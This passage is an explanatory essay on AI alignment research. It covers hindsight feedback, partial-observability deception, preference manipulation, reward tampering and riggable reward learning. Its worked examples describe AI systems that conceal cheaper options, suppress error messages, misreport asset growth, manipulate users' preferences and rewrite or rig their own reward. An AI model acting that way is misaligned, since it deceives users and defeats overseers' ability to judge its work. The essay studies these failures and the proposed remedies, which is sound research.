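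The study covers a narrow range of advice because it used only ten scenarios, with chatbot replies that the researchers had generated in advance. Participants made hypothetical purchases and typically finished within five minutes. They gave the later rating moments after the earlier one, so the study tests the effect of learning a fact about a product, but not the effect of owning and using it.

### How late the rating has to be

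Advice can also have consequences that last for years. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues prove how close a rating after $N$ steps comes to that of someone who has seen every consequence. They assume that preferences stay fixed and that the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, and they discount later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The first version of *RLHS* also states the assumption that people can accurately estimate all the rewards they have received so far, which the colonoscopy patients could not do.

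Let $\Delta$ be the difference in total reward between two pieces of advice, as it stands after $N$ steps. The true difference, counting all later consequences, can be larger or smaller by at most

$$\epsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

This is the most that all the rewards after step $N$ could add or subtract. The theorem then assumes a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry rule, with a number $\beta$ for how reliably she picks the better option. The probability that she prefers one piece of advice to the other lies between

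$$\sigma(\beta(\Delta - \epsilon_N)) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(\beta(\Delta + \epsilon_N)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

As $N$ grows, $\epsilon_N$ shrinks towards zero and her choices approach those of a rater who has seen everything.

The necessary wait depends heavily on $\gamma$. Suppose each step is a day and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon_N$ falls below 0.1 after 50 days. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this takes 756 days. A short wait is enough only if the designer gives little weight to the distant future, which would be inappropriate for a chatbot that advises on pensions.

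The theorem is about the accuracy of the ratings. It does not prove that a chatbot trained on them will give better advice, and it does not cover errors in a simulated outcome.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as hindsight. If she complains that she asked for a yes or a no, the method shows the model her complaint and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier reply. Training then discourages the words that became less likely. This needs no rating or simulation, but a customer who asks for advice on buying a television will usually send her next message before the television arrives, when she can't yet tell how well the advice worked out.

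### Consequences the rater never sees

Waiting to rate advice doesn't help if its consequences stay hidden. In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950 and Option B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only A had them, so the customer chose A. Utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, but a customer who knew only about A would have no reason to mark the chatbot down, since A met the requirement and nothing in the outcome would reveal the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

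False warnings are even harder to detect. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that none of the televisions has 8K, she leaves without buying one and may never find out that the chatbot was wrong. In the human study, people who didn't buy received no further information before they rated the service again.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why raters who see only part of what happened can reward deception. Their rater observes part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest and rates the total reward she expects under that belief. Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may differ from its true value, $J$. Let $E^{+}$ be the average amount by which she overestimates a policy's trajectories, and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

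$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi).$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is not the policy that is truly best. Compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means the rater overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more. They call it overjustification when a policy sacrifices real value so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if each situation always produces the same observation.

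"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater gives −5 to a failed installation with a visible error, −6 to one with a hidden error and 0 to skipping the installation. When the log contains no message, she assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure and $1-p$ to a skipped installation, so she rates the empty log at $-6p$. If $p$ is below five sixths, hiding a failure earns a higher rating than showing it.

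This argument doesn't depend on when the rater gives her rating, so a delay helps only if it brings her new observations. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely reports that they are growing. If the system's reports are her only source of information, her rating may be no more accurate after ten years than after one.

A designer who knew exactly what the rater believes could correct for some of this. In four small tests with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues' corrected method found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck. But some information is missing from the ratings altogether. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors, so the ratings cannot show whether the rater would value the two settings differently.

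### Errors in the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do not give the chatbot an incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, because its advice cannot affect them. But the chatbot can still gain from an error that is already there. If the world model gives the television without 8K a 75 per cent chance of having it, that television's expected hindsight value is 0.75 × 2,000 + 0.25 × 500 − 1,010 = $615, compared with $562 for the television that does have 8K. Training would again reward the false assurance whenever this error came up.

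A weaker world model reduced utility only modestly. When Llama-2-7B, the same model as the untrained chatbot, replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the world model, utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. However, the outcome of buying a product with listed features is much easier to simulate than the consequences of, say, leaving a job.

Using one model as both adviser and simulator carries a further risk, because training the adviser can make its simulations less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied a language model that at first accurately predicted what would happen when a robot pushed an object. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge shifted 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation.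 A developer who trains an adviser on comparisons would therefore be safer running the simulations on a separate, unchanged copy.

The simulated customer can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues checked theirs against real people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish high accuracy, since a simulator that agreed with the majority only three times in four would get all ten right about 6 per cent of the time. *TellOnce* (2026) tested simulated users on the harder task of recovering the preferences behind 357 corrections that five AI researchers had made to coding assistants. The simulated users succeeded about two thirds of the time.

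### Mistaken beliefs and changed preferences

Even a perfect simulation would not stop a chatbot from influencing what people want. The first version of *RLHS* explicitly assumes that a person's preferences stay constant, and the formulas above use the same $w$ throughout. In the experiments, each simulated customer's prompt contained an absolute requirement, and the researchers gave the human participants theirs. A chatbot therefore had little to gain from persuading anyone to want something else.

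A real customer might be persuadable. Suppose the chatbot admits that the $1,010 television doesn't have 8K, but talks her into caring about the look of the set instead of the sharpness of the picture. The television is now worth $1,800 to her. She buys it, gets exactly what she expected and rates her gain at $790. Honest advice would have left her preferences alone and gained her $562, so hindsight feedback favours the persuasion, even though she has lost $510 by her original preferences.

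Hindsight feedback corrects the false assurance because the outcome contradicts something the customer believed, but in this case the outcome contradicts none of her beliefs. The same is true of Bob's feed if, after being influenced, Bob likes what he watched and has no false beliefs about it. A designer could show the customer all the facts and ask her again, as with the colonoscopy patients, but that would not reverse a change in what she wants.

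Many persuasive remarks change both what people believe and what they care about. If the chatbot tells the customer that she couldn't see the difference in sharpness from her sofa, she can test that claim at home. But the remark may also make her stop caring about sharpness, so that she never tests it.

The simulation could score every outcome by the customer's original preferences, which would return the persuasion's score to −$510. But applying the same rule to the language learner would mean scoring her course by the preferences she had before her first lesson, when she hated grammar drills.

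## The fitness coach: which self should give the verdict

Scoring by earlier preferences would protect the television customer from persuasion, but it would also cancel the language course. A designer therefore has to decide when a person's later judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues show how hard this is with a story using the same numbers as Bob's feed.

Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. At each time step, her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. A nudge energises her, and a step without one leaves her tired. When she is tired, she wants no nudges, but when she is energised, she wants them even for times when she is tired, although she knows she won't want them then.

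| | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Bob's ratings are the same as in the conspiracy feed example, so constant nudging is best under the final-reward objective at every horizon, and under the real-time objective at horizons of three steps or more. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed.

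### Two stories with one set of numbers

Diana's model becomes Bob's if we rename "tired" to "natural", "energised" to "influenced" and "nudge" to "show conspiracy content". The ratings, the actions and the rules for how the person changes are the same. Any formula, existing or future, that uses only these three things will therefore give the same recommendation in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues suppose that energised Diana and natural Bob are the right judges. The trainer should then nudge Diana and Bob's feed should stay blank, but no single formula over these numbers gives the right answer in both cases. They also combine the cases into one larger model, where the system meets Diana or Bob at random and any general rule the designer chooses will fail one of them.

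The conclusion depends on the two verdicts being different. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wishes when she is tired can apply the same rule to both people and leave both alone. Carroll and colleagues take this view seriously, because nudging Diana may be paternalistic. But the problem remains in any example where someone approves of one change and condemns another with the same numbers.

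A designer could also write a rule that refers to Diana and Bob by name. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is easy for two simple examples. It would be much harder for a social media feed, where any choice of content may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and the designer can't list every case beforehand.

### Facts missing from the model

One could reply that the table leaves out the facts that matter. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer to make her exercise, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. The trainer may have told her the truth, and the feed may have shown him false claims. If the model included these facts, the two cases would differ.

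Suppose we add to the model a third state of mind for each person, from the Sunday evening when they set up the system. Sunday Diana rates nudges at 50 and inaction at 0, while Sunday Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 and a blank feed at 10. Under a rule that scores every step by the Sunday self, the system now nudges Diana and shows Bob a blank feed instead of conspiracy content.

This answers the argument for this pair, but the designer had to decide that the Sunday self has authority. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, it is less obvious which self should have it. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may be right to hold her to her plan, or she may have reconsidered and be entitled to the food.

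Carroll and colleagues agree that the missing facts are part of the problem, but doubt that designers can collect them all, especially as ratings. Scores from different people or different selves may also lack a common scale, so the same number could mean different things. Two cases that call for opposite treatment could then have identical tables of scores, even if the tables accurately recorded what each self wants.

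### When later approval counts

The usual defence of Diana's trainer is that she will be glad of the nudge. Policymakers make a similar argument for nudges in general, such as changing the default option on a form. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the standard in his title ambiguous and distinguishes three kinds of case:

- people have clear preferences beforehand, and the nudge helps them to satisfy those preferences;
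- people have a self-control problem, and the nudge helps them to overcome it;
- people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it.

Diana seems to belong in the self-control category and Bob among those whose new preferences come from the influence itself, but the table alone can't confirm this. If Diana has long wanted to exercise but tiredness gets in the way, the trainer helps her do what she already wanted. If she never cared about exercise until the trainer got her to like it, her case is closer to Bob's.

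Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, give two reasons for letting people's own judgements decide: it respects their authority over their lives, and they may be uniquely well placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. Carroll and colleagues read an earlier paper by Paul and Sunstein (2019) as endorsing a nudge if the person judges herself better off after it, a test Influenced Bob would pass. They also report the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's objection, from a 2022 paper on nudging, that this test can mislead when the nudge manipulates people into having different preferences.

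Later approval can mislead even without a manipulator. In an example from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She would much rather have the healthy child, but if she conceives now, she will probably love the child she has and value it above any other. Her later gladness would be predictable and sincere, but it seems a poor reason not to wait.

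She is glad because she is attached to a particular child, but if she waited, she would also become attached to the child she had then. Her gladness is therefore weak evidence of which choice was better. A designer can test Diana's approval in the same way, by asking whether she would have been just as glad of a quiet evening if the trainer had left her alone. She would not, because tired Diana gives rest only 10 and energised Diana gives exercise 100, though this answer relies on comparing the scores of different selves.

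Pettigrew (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a person must consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues add that Pettigrew means the person's overall values, which give some weight to what she values at other times. This could decide Diana's case, because tired Diana may hate the nudge but still endorse it when she considers the rest of her week.

Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, shows how that could work. He values seriousness and sees joking as a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will move towards hers. His later self would approve of the change, and so does his present self, although he doesn't yet care for the jokes. If tired Diana wants to become someone who likes exercise, the trainer has her permission in the same sense. As with Derek's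 conditional ambition, though, the model does not represent such a wish separately.

### Changes nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines choices where people can't rely on their present judgement in the usual way. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes the book's two central definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says that falling in love for the first time can be both.

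Someone facing such a choice doesn't know what the new life will be like, and she may come to judge it by preferences she doesn't have yet. Carroll and colleagues summarise Paul as arguing that decisions which change the self have no rational basis.

One objection is that people can learn from others. A woman who doesn't know what motherhood will feel like can still find out how many mothers are satisfied with it, and an AI system might have records of thousands of people who made the same choice. Such records help with the first difficulty but not the second. They might show that nearly everyone who joined a cult was glad to have joined, but that would not settle whether an assistant should recommend joining.

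Paul also suggests that discovery can be a reason for choosing. As Rushton presents her view in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, living authentically partly involves discovering what it is like to live with one's choices, including the new preferences that result. This discovery can have value even if the choice brings hardship. But Bob would also discover something by becoming a conspiracy theorist, so the value of discovery doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. It also justifies a person making a choice herself much more than it justifies an assistant making it for her.

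Diana's case is easier than Derek's in this respect. She has presumably felt energised before, so she knows roughly what the trainer is offering, whereas Derek has never lived as a poet and can't be sure what his ambition would bring him.

Paul and Sunstein now conclude that people's own judgement may give no unique answer about life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They allow that a standard of welfare might settle the matter, though there are serious questions about whether the different lives can be compared.

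People can also regret either choice. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Neither option satisfies the rule that she should do what she will later approve of.

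### Giving each self a share of the vote

Pettigrew proposes weighing the selves against each other. His blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes how he treated himself as a collective of selves with different values when he had to decide whether to adopt a child. His past, present and future values can all count, and some can count more than others, so that no single moment decides for his whole life.

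In a simple version for Diana, energised Diana gets a fixed weight $w$ and tired Diana gets the rest:

$$U_w(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[w\,R_{\text{energised}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + (1-w)\,R_{\text{tired}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

A nudge scores $100w - 100(1-w) = 200w - 100$, and a quiet step scores $-100w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 110w$, so the trainer does best to nudge whenever $w$ is above 11/31 (about 0.35). Equal weights would therefore favour nudging Diana, as well as converting Bob.

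A designer could make the coach nudge Diana but not Bob by giving energised Diana a weight of 0.6 and influenced Bob a weight of 0.1. The formula doesn't supply these weights, so someone has to decide beforehand that influenced Bob's verdict should count for less.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework makes significant progress but raise two difficulties. If people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose energised Diana gives her energised self a weight of 0.6, and tired Diana lowers it to 0.3. She schedules a week of nudges on Sunday, when she is energised, and cancels them on Monday, when she is tired. The weights may also count the same concern twice. Tired Diana's −100 may already reflect how much she cares about what her energised self wants, in which case counting that self's preferences separately gives them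 too much influence.

### How the change came about

Another option is to judge a change by how it happened rather than by who approves of it. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change, the problem of which changes an AI system may bring about in people whose values are malleable. On this kind of view, it matters whether the trainer truthfully tells Diana that she usually feels better after a run and lets her decide, or frightens her with invented health warnings.

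Both methods could move Diana from tired to energised with the same probability. The transition rule in Carroll and colleagues' model includes that probability but not her reasons for changing. A standard based on legitimacy depends on such reasons, which the identical-numbers argument leaves out. This helps explain why the trainer and the feed can deserve different verdicts.

The standard is hard to specify. Honest argument can lead someone to a view she would now find horrifying, and a mild deception can help her keep a promise to herself. People also disagree about where persuasion becomes pressure, and their answers may change along with their other values. Carroll and colleagues consider several objectives meant to avoid drawing this line.

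### Letting the first self decide

The initial-reward objective gives every rating to the self who was there before the system acted:

$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

It assumes that a system has no reason to change a person's later judgements if those judgements don't affect its score. This protects natural Bob but leaves tired Diana on the couch. However, if Bob is already influenced when he starts using the system, it will show him conspiracy content from then on. If he somehow recovers, it will influence him again, against his current wishes.

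Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because influenced Bob will repeat that he wants the content. A therapy chatbot could cause similar harm if it learned a user's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking. It might keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

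A system can also lock in a person's preferences by preventing them from doing things that would change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which doing a job makes the player enjoy it more. A player who initially cares about the score and delivering plates, but not about handling onions, would come to like both jobs equally after putting one onion in a pot. A robot that evaluates outcomes by the player's initial preferences has an incentive to stop the player from adding that onion, even when adding it would raise the score.

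People sometimes want to be locked in. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can make an irreversible choice now to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children, but he wants to commit it anyway. Unlike the cook, who hasn't asked anyone to keep him away from onions, Fernando would be choosing the lock-in deliberately.

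The objective's assumption can also fail outright, because satisfying the first self may require changing the person. Derek's first self wants to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

### Following the life without the system

People's judgements change even without an AI system. The natural-shifts objective allows for this by using the selves they would have had if the system had done nothing:

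$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

It assumes that how a person would develop without the system is a fair guide to what she should want. Each possible self is weighted by its probability. Suppose a neighbour would get Diana out for a run on 40 per cent of mornings, so that energised Diana has a weight of 0.4. A nudge then scores −20 and a quiet morning −34, so the trainer nudges her every morning. If the neighbour would get her out on only 30 per cent of mornings, the scores are −40 and −23, and the trainer never nudges her.

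The same arithmetic applies to Bob. If his brother would have drawn him into conspiracy theories 40 per cent of the time, the feed should show him only conspiracy theories. Under this objective, whatever would have happened anyway counts as a good reason for the system to act, even if the cause would have been bad luck or someone else's manipulation.

It also gives up on helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, and can still lead the system to change them. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the objective scores every outcome by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant makes him a poet. Similarly, a reader who would have kept trusting the feed gets clickbait, because her trusting self rates it above news and the objective ignores her preferences after she becomes disillusioned.

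### Forbidding influence

The strict ban on influence considered for Bob's feed keeps the real-time objective but limits the choice of policies:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\xi^\theta$ is the person's path through states of mind. The assumption is that real-time scores are a good guide once the system can't raise them by changing the person. A system following this rule would leave Bob, Derek and Diana alone. It also couldn't do most of what people want from teachers and therapists, since a lesson that changes what the learner believes or enjoys changes her state of mind. If nearly everything the system says affects someone, it may have very little left to do.

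### Asking every self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal permits influence if every self prefers it to the system doing nothing. Let $G_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total of the ratings that the self in state of mind $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$ over all $H$ steps. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$G_\theta(\pi) \geq G_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

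From the policies that pass, the system picks one where no self can do better without another doing worse. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD. It is based on the assumption that a change is safe if no self objects to it.

The rule can permit real help. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor either way. Each future self would prefer the career it ended up with, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting methods might help share the gains fairly between the selves.

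Diana's selves don't agree in this way. Over $H$ steps, tired Diana gives a plan with $k$ nudges a total of $10(H-k) - 100k$, or $10H - 110k$. She gives inaction $10H$, so even one nudge fails the test. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings only inaction passes.

Diana also has a veto in every state of mind the system could produce, including ones its plan would never produce. If hostile messages could make her hate all exercise, the version of her that hates exercise can block a plan that contains no hostile messages.

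Unanimity can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and because he always falls one short, he drinks two. His original self rates two units at 0 and one unit at −1. His anxious self rates two units at −5 and would rate one unit even lower. Both selves prefer the plan that frightens him, so the unanimity rule adopts it. The rule misses the harm of the anxiety itself, because the anxiety lowers the anxious self's ratings of both plans equally and doesn't affect the original self's ratings. The real-time objective compares the anxious self's −5 with the original self's −1, so under that objective the system leaves Charlie alone.

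### What each objective would do

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each example and add their own assessment of it. They describe these assessments as judgements that readers may reject. When several policies tie for best, they list the one that seems least desirable.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence: undesirable | Do nothing: desirable | News, with clickbait last: desirable | Nudge: hard to assess |
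| Final-reward | Influence: undesirable | Make him a poet, then release him: undesirable | News: desirable | Nudge: hard to assess |
| Initial-reward | Do nothing: desirable | Make him a poet: undesirable | Clickbait: undesirable | Do nothing: roughly desirable |
| Natural-shifts | Do nothing: desirable | Make him a poet: undesirable | Clickbait: undesirable | Do nothing: roughly desirable |
| Real-time without influence | Do nothing: desirable | Do nothing: desirable | News: desirable | Do nothing: roughly desirable |
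| Every self must agree | Do nothing: desirable | Do nothing: desirable | News: desirable | Do nothing: roughly desirable |

The initial-reward entries assume that Bob starts out natural and Diana starts out tired. If Bob starts out influenced and Diana starts out energised, the initial-reward objective favours influence in both cases.

Bob's and Diana's columns contain the same action in every row, as the identical-numbers argument implies. Only the assessments differ. Carroll and colleagues are less sure that the trainer should nudge Diana than their argument might suggest. They find constant nudging hard to assess and leaving her alone roughly acceptable.

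The two most cautious objectives receive the best assessments, but they choose inaction in all four cases (for the feed, news counts as inaction). Inaction is at least tolerable in each case, so the comparison doesn't show the harm caution can do. The language course would be a harder test, because a ban on influence would exclude it and the learner's earlier self would probably veto it.

### Agents that don't anticipate a change of judge

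Some technical remedies change how a system plans instead of choosing a better judge. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) consider systems that could interfere with their own reward. They define reward tampering as changing the objective to match reality, when the system should change reality to match the objective.

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a program that earns one point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. An ordinary system that could rewrite its reward function might make rocks earn a point too, if rocks were easier to reach. Everitt and Hutter don't expect locks or encryption to stop a sufficiently capable system, so they look for objectives that remove the incentive. They use cause-and-effect diagrams to find paths that lead from an action, through a change in the reward function, to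 higher reward, and each of their solutions removes such a path.

One solution is to make the system plan as though its present reward function will never change. The program then expects every extra rock to cost it a point, even after a rewrite, so rewriting has no appeal. Carroll and colleagues describe the equivalent for a changing person. At each step $t$, the system chooses the first action of the plan that maximises

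$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+j},a_{t+j},s_{t+j+1})\right].$$

The system scores every future step in the plan by the person's current judgement. After she changes, it plans again using her new judgement. If Bob has been influenced and then recovers by chance, the system stops showing him conspiracy content, whereas a system using the initial-reward objective would convert him again.

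The system can still change Derek's preferences by accident, because it doesn't anticipate that they will change. In the simplified version of his story, a system that looks at least two steps ahead encourages ambitious Derek because he wants to be a poet. At the next step he hates being one, so the system stops, his ambition returns, and the system encourages him again. Over ten steps he spends five as an unhappy poet, for a real-time total of −50.

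The system also shows clickbait to a trusting reader, on the assumption that she will stay trusting. This still counts as an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which includes side effects. They report that researchers who favour such designs generally assume that accidental influence does less harm than influence a system has a direct incentive to exert. A simulated recommender has shown that this isn't always true.

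Everitt and Hutter distinguish between two kinds of system. The first has no incentive to prevent its user from correcting its objective, and the second also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to correct it. A system that ignores future changes may be of the first kind, but it has no reason to preserve that ability. If a plan suited Diana today but would leave her unable to reconsider it next year, the system would not count that as a loss.

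### Learning that the system can't rig

Stuart Armstrong and co-authors developed a related approach to how a system learns which reward function is correct. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner wants it to cook or to wash. If it can pull a lever that determines which job counts as correct, it will choose the one that gives it more reward, while appearing to learn its task.

Let $\rho(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after the complete history $h$. The process is unriggable if the system's policy can't change this probability on average:

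$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\rho(R \mid h)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\rho(R \mid h)\right] \quad \text{for all policies } \pi \text{ and } \pi'.$$

The robot may still ask its owner what he wants. His answer will change its estimate, but before it asks, it can't expect the question to make "cook" more likely. The process fails the test if the robot can get the answer it prefers by phrasing the question differently.

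The final-reward objective is riggable in this sense because the system controls which reward function it "learns". If it shows Bob conspiracy content at the last step, influenced Bob is certain to be the judge. If it does nothing, the judge is certain to be natural Bob.

A coin toss before the interaction would prevent this. If heads gives all the ratings to influenced Bob and tails gives them all to natural Bob, the system cannot change the odds. But if the system has to act before it receives the result, its expected reward weights the two selves equally, as in Pettigrew's approach. Each step of conspiracy content then has an expected reward of 0, compared with −45 for each step of inaction, so the system still converts him.

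To make the system leave Bob alone, the designer would have to lower influenced Bob's chance of judging to less than 11 in 31. For the trainer to nudge Diana, energised Diana's chance would have to be more than 11 in 31. Neither coin could be rigged, so the designer would need some other reason to give them different odds.
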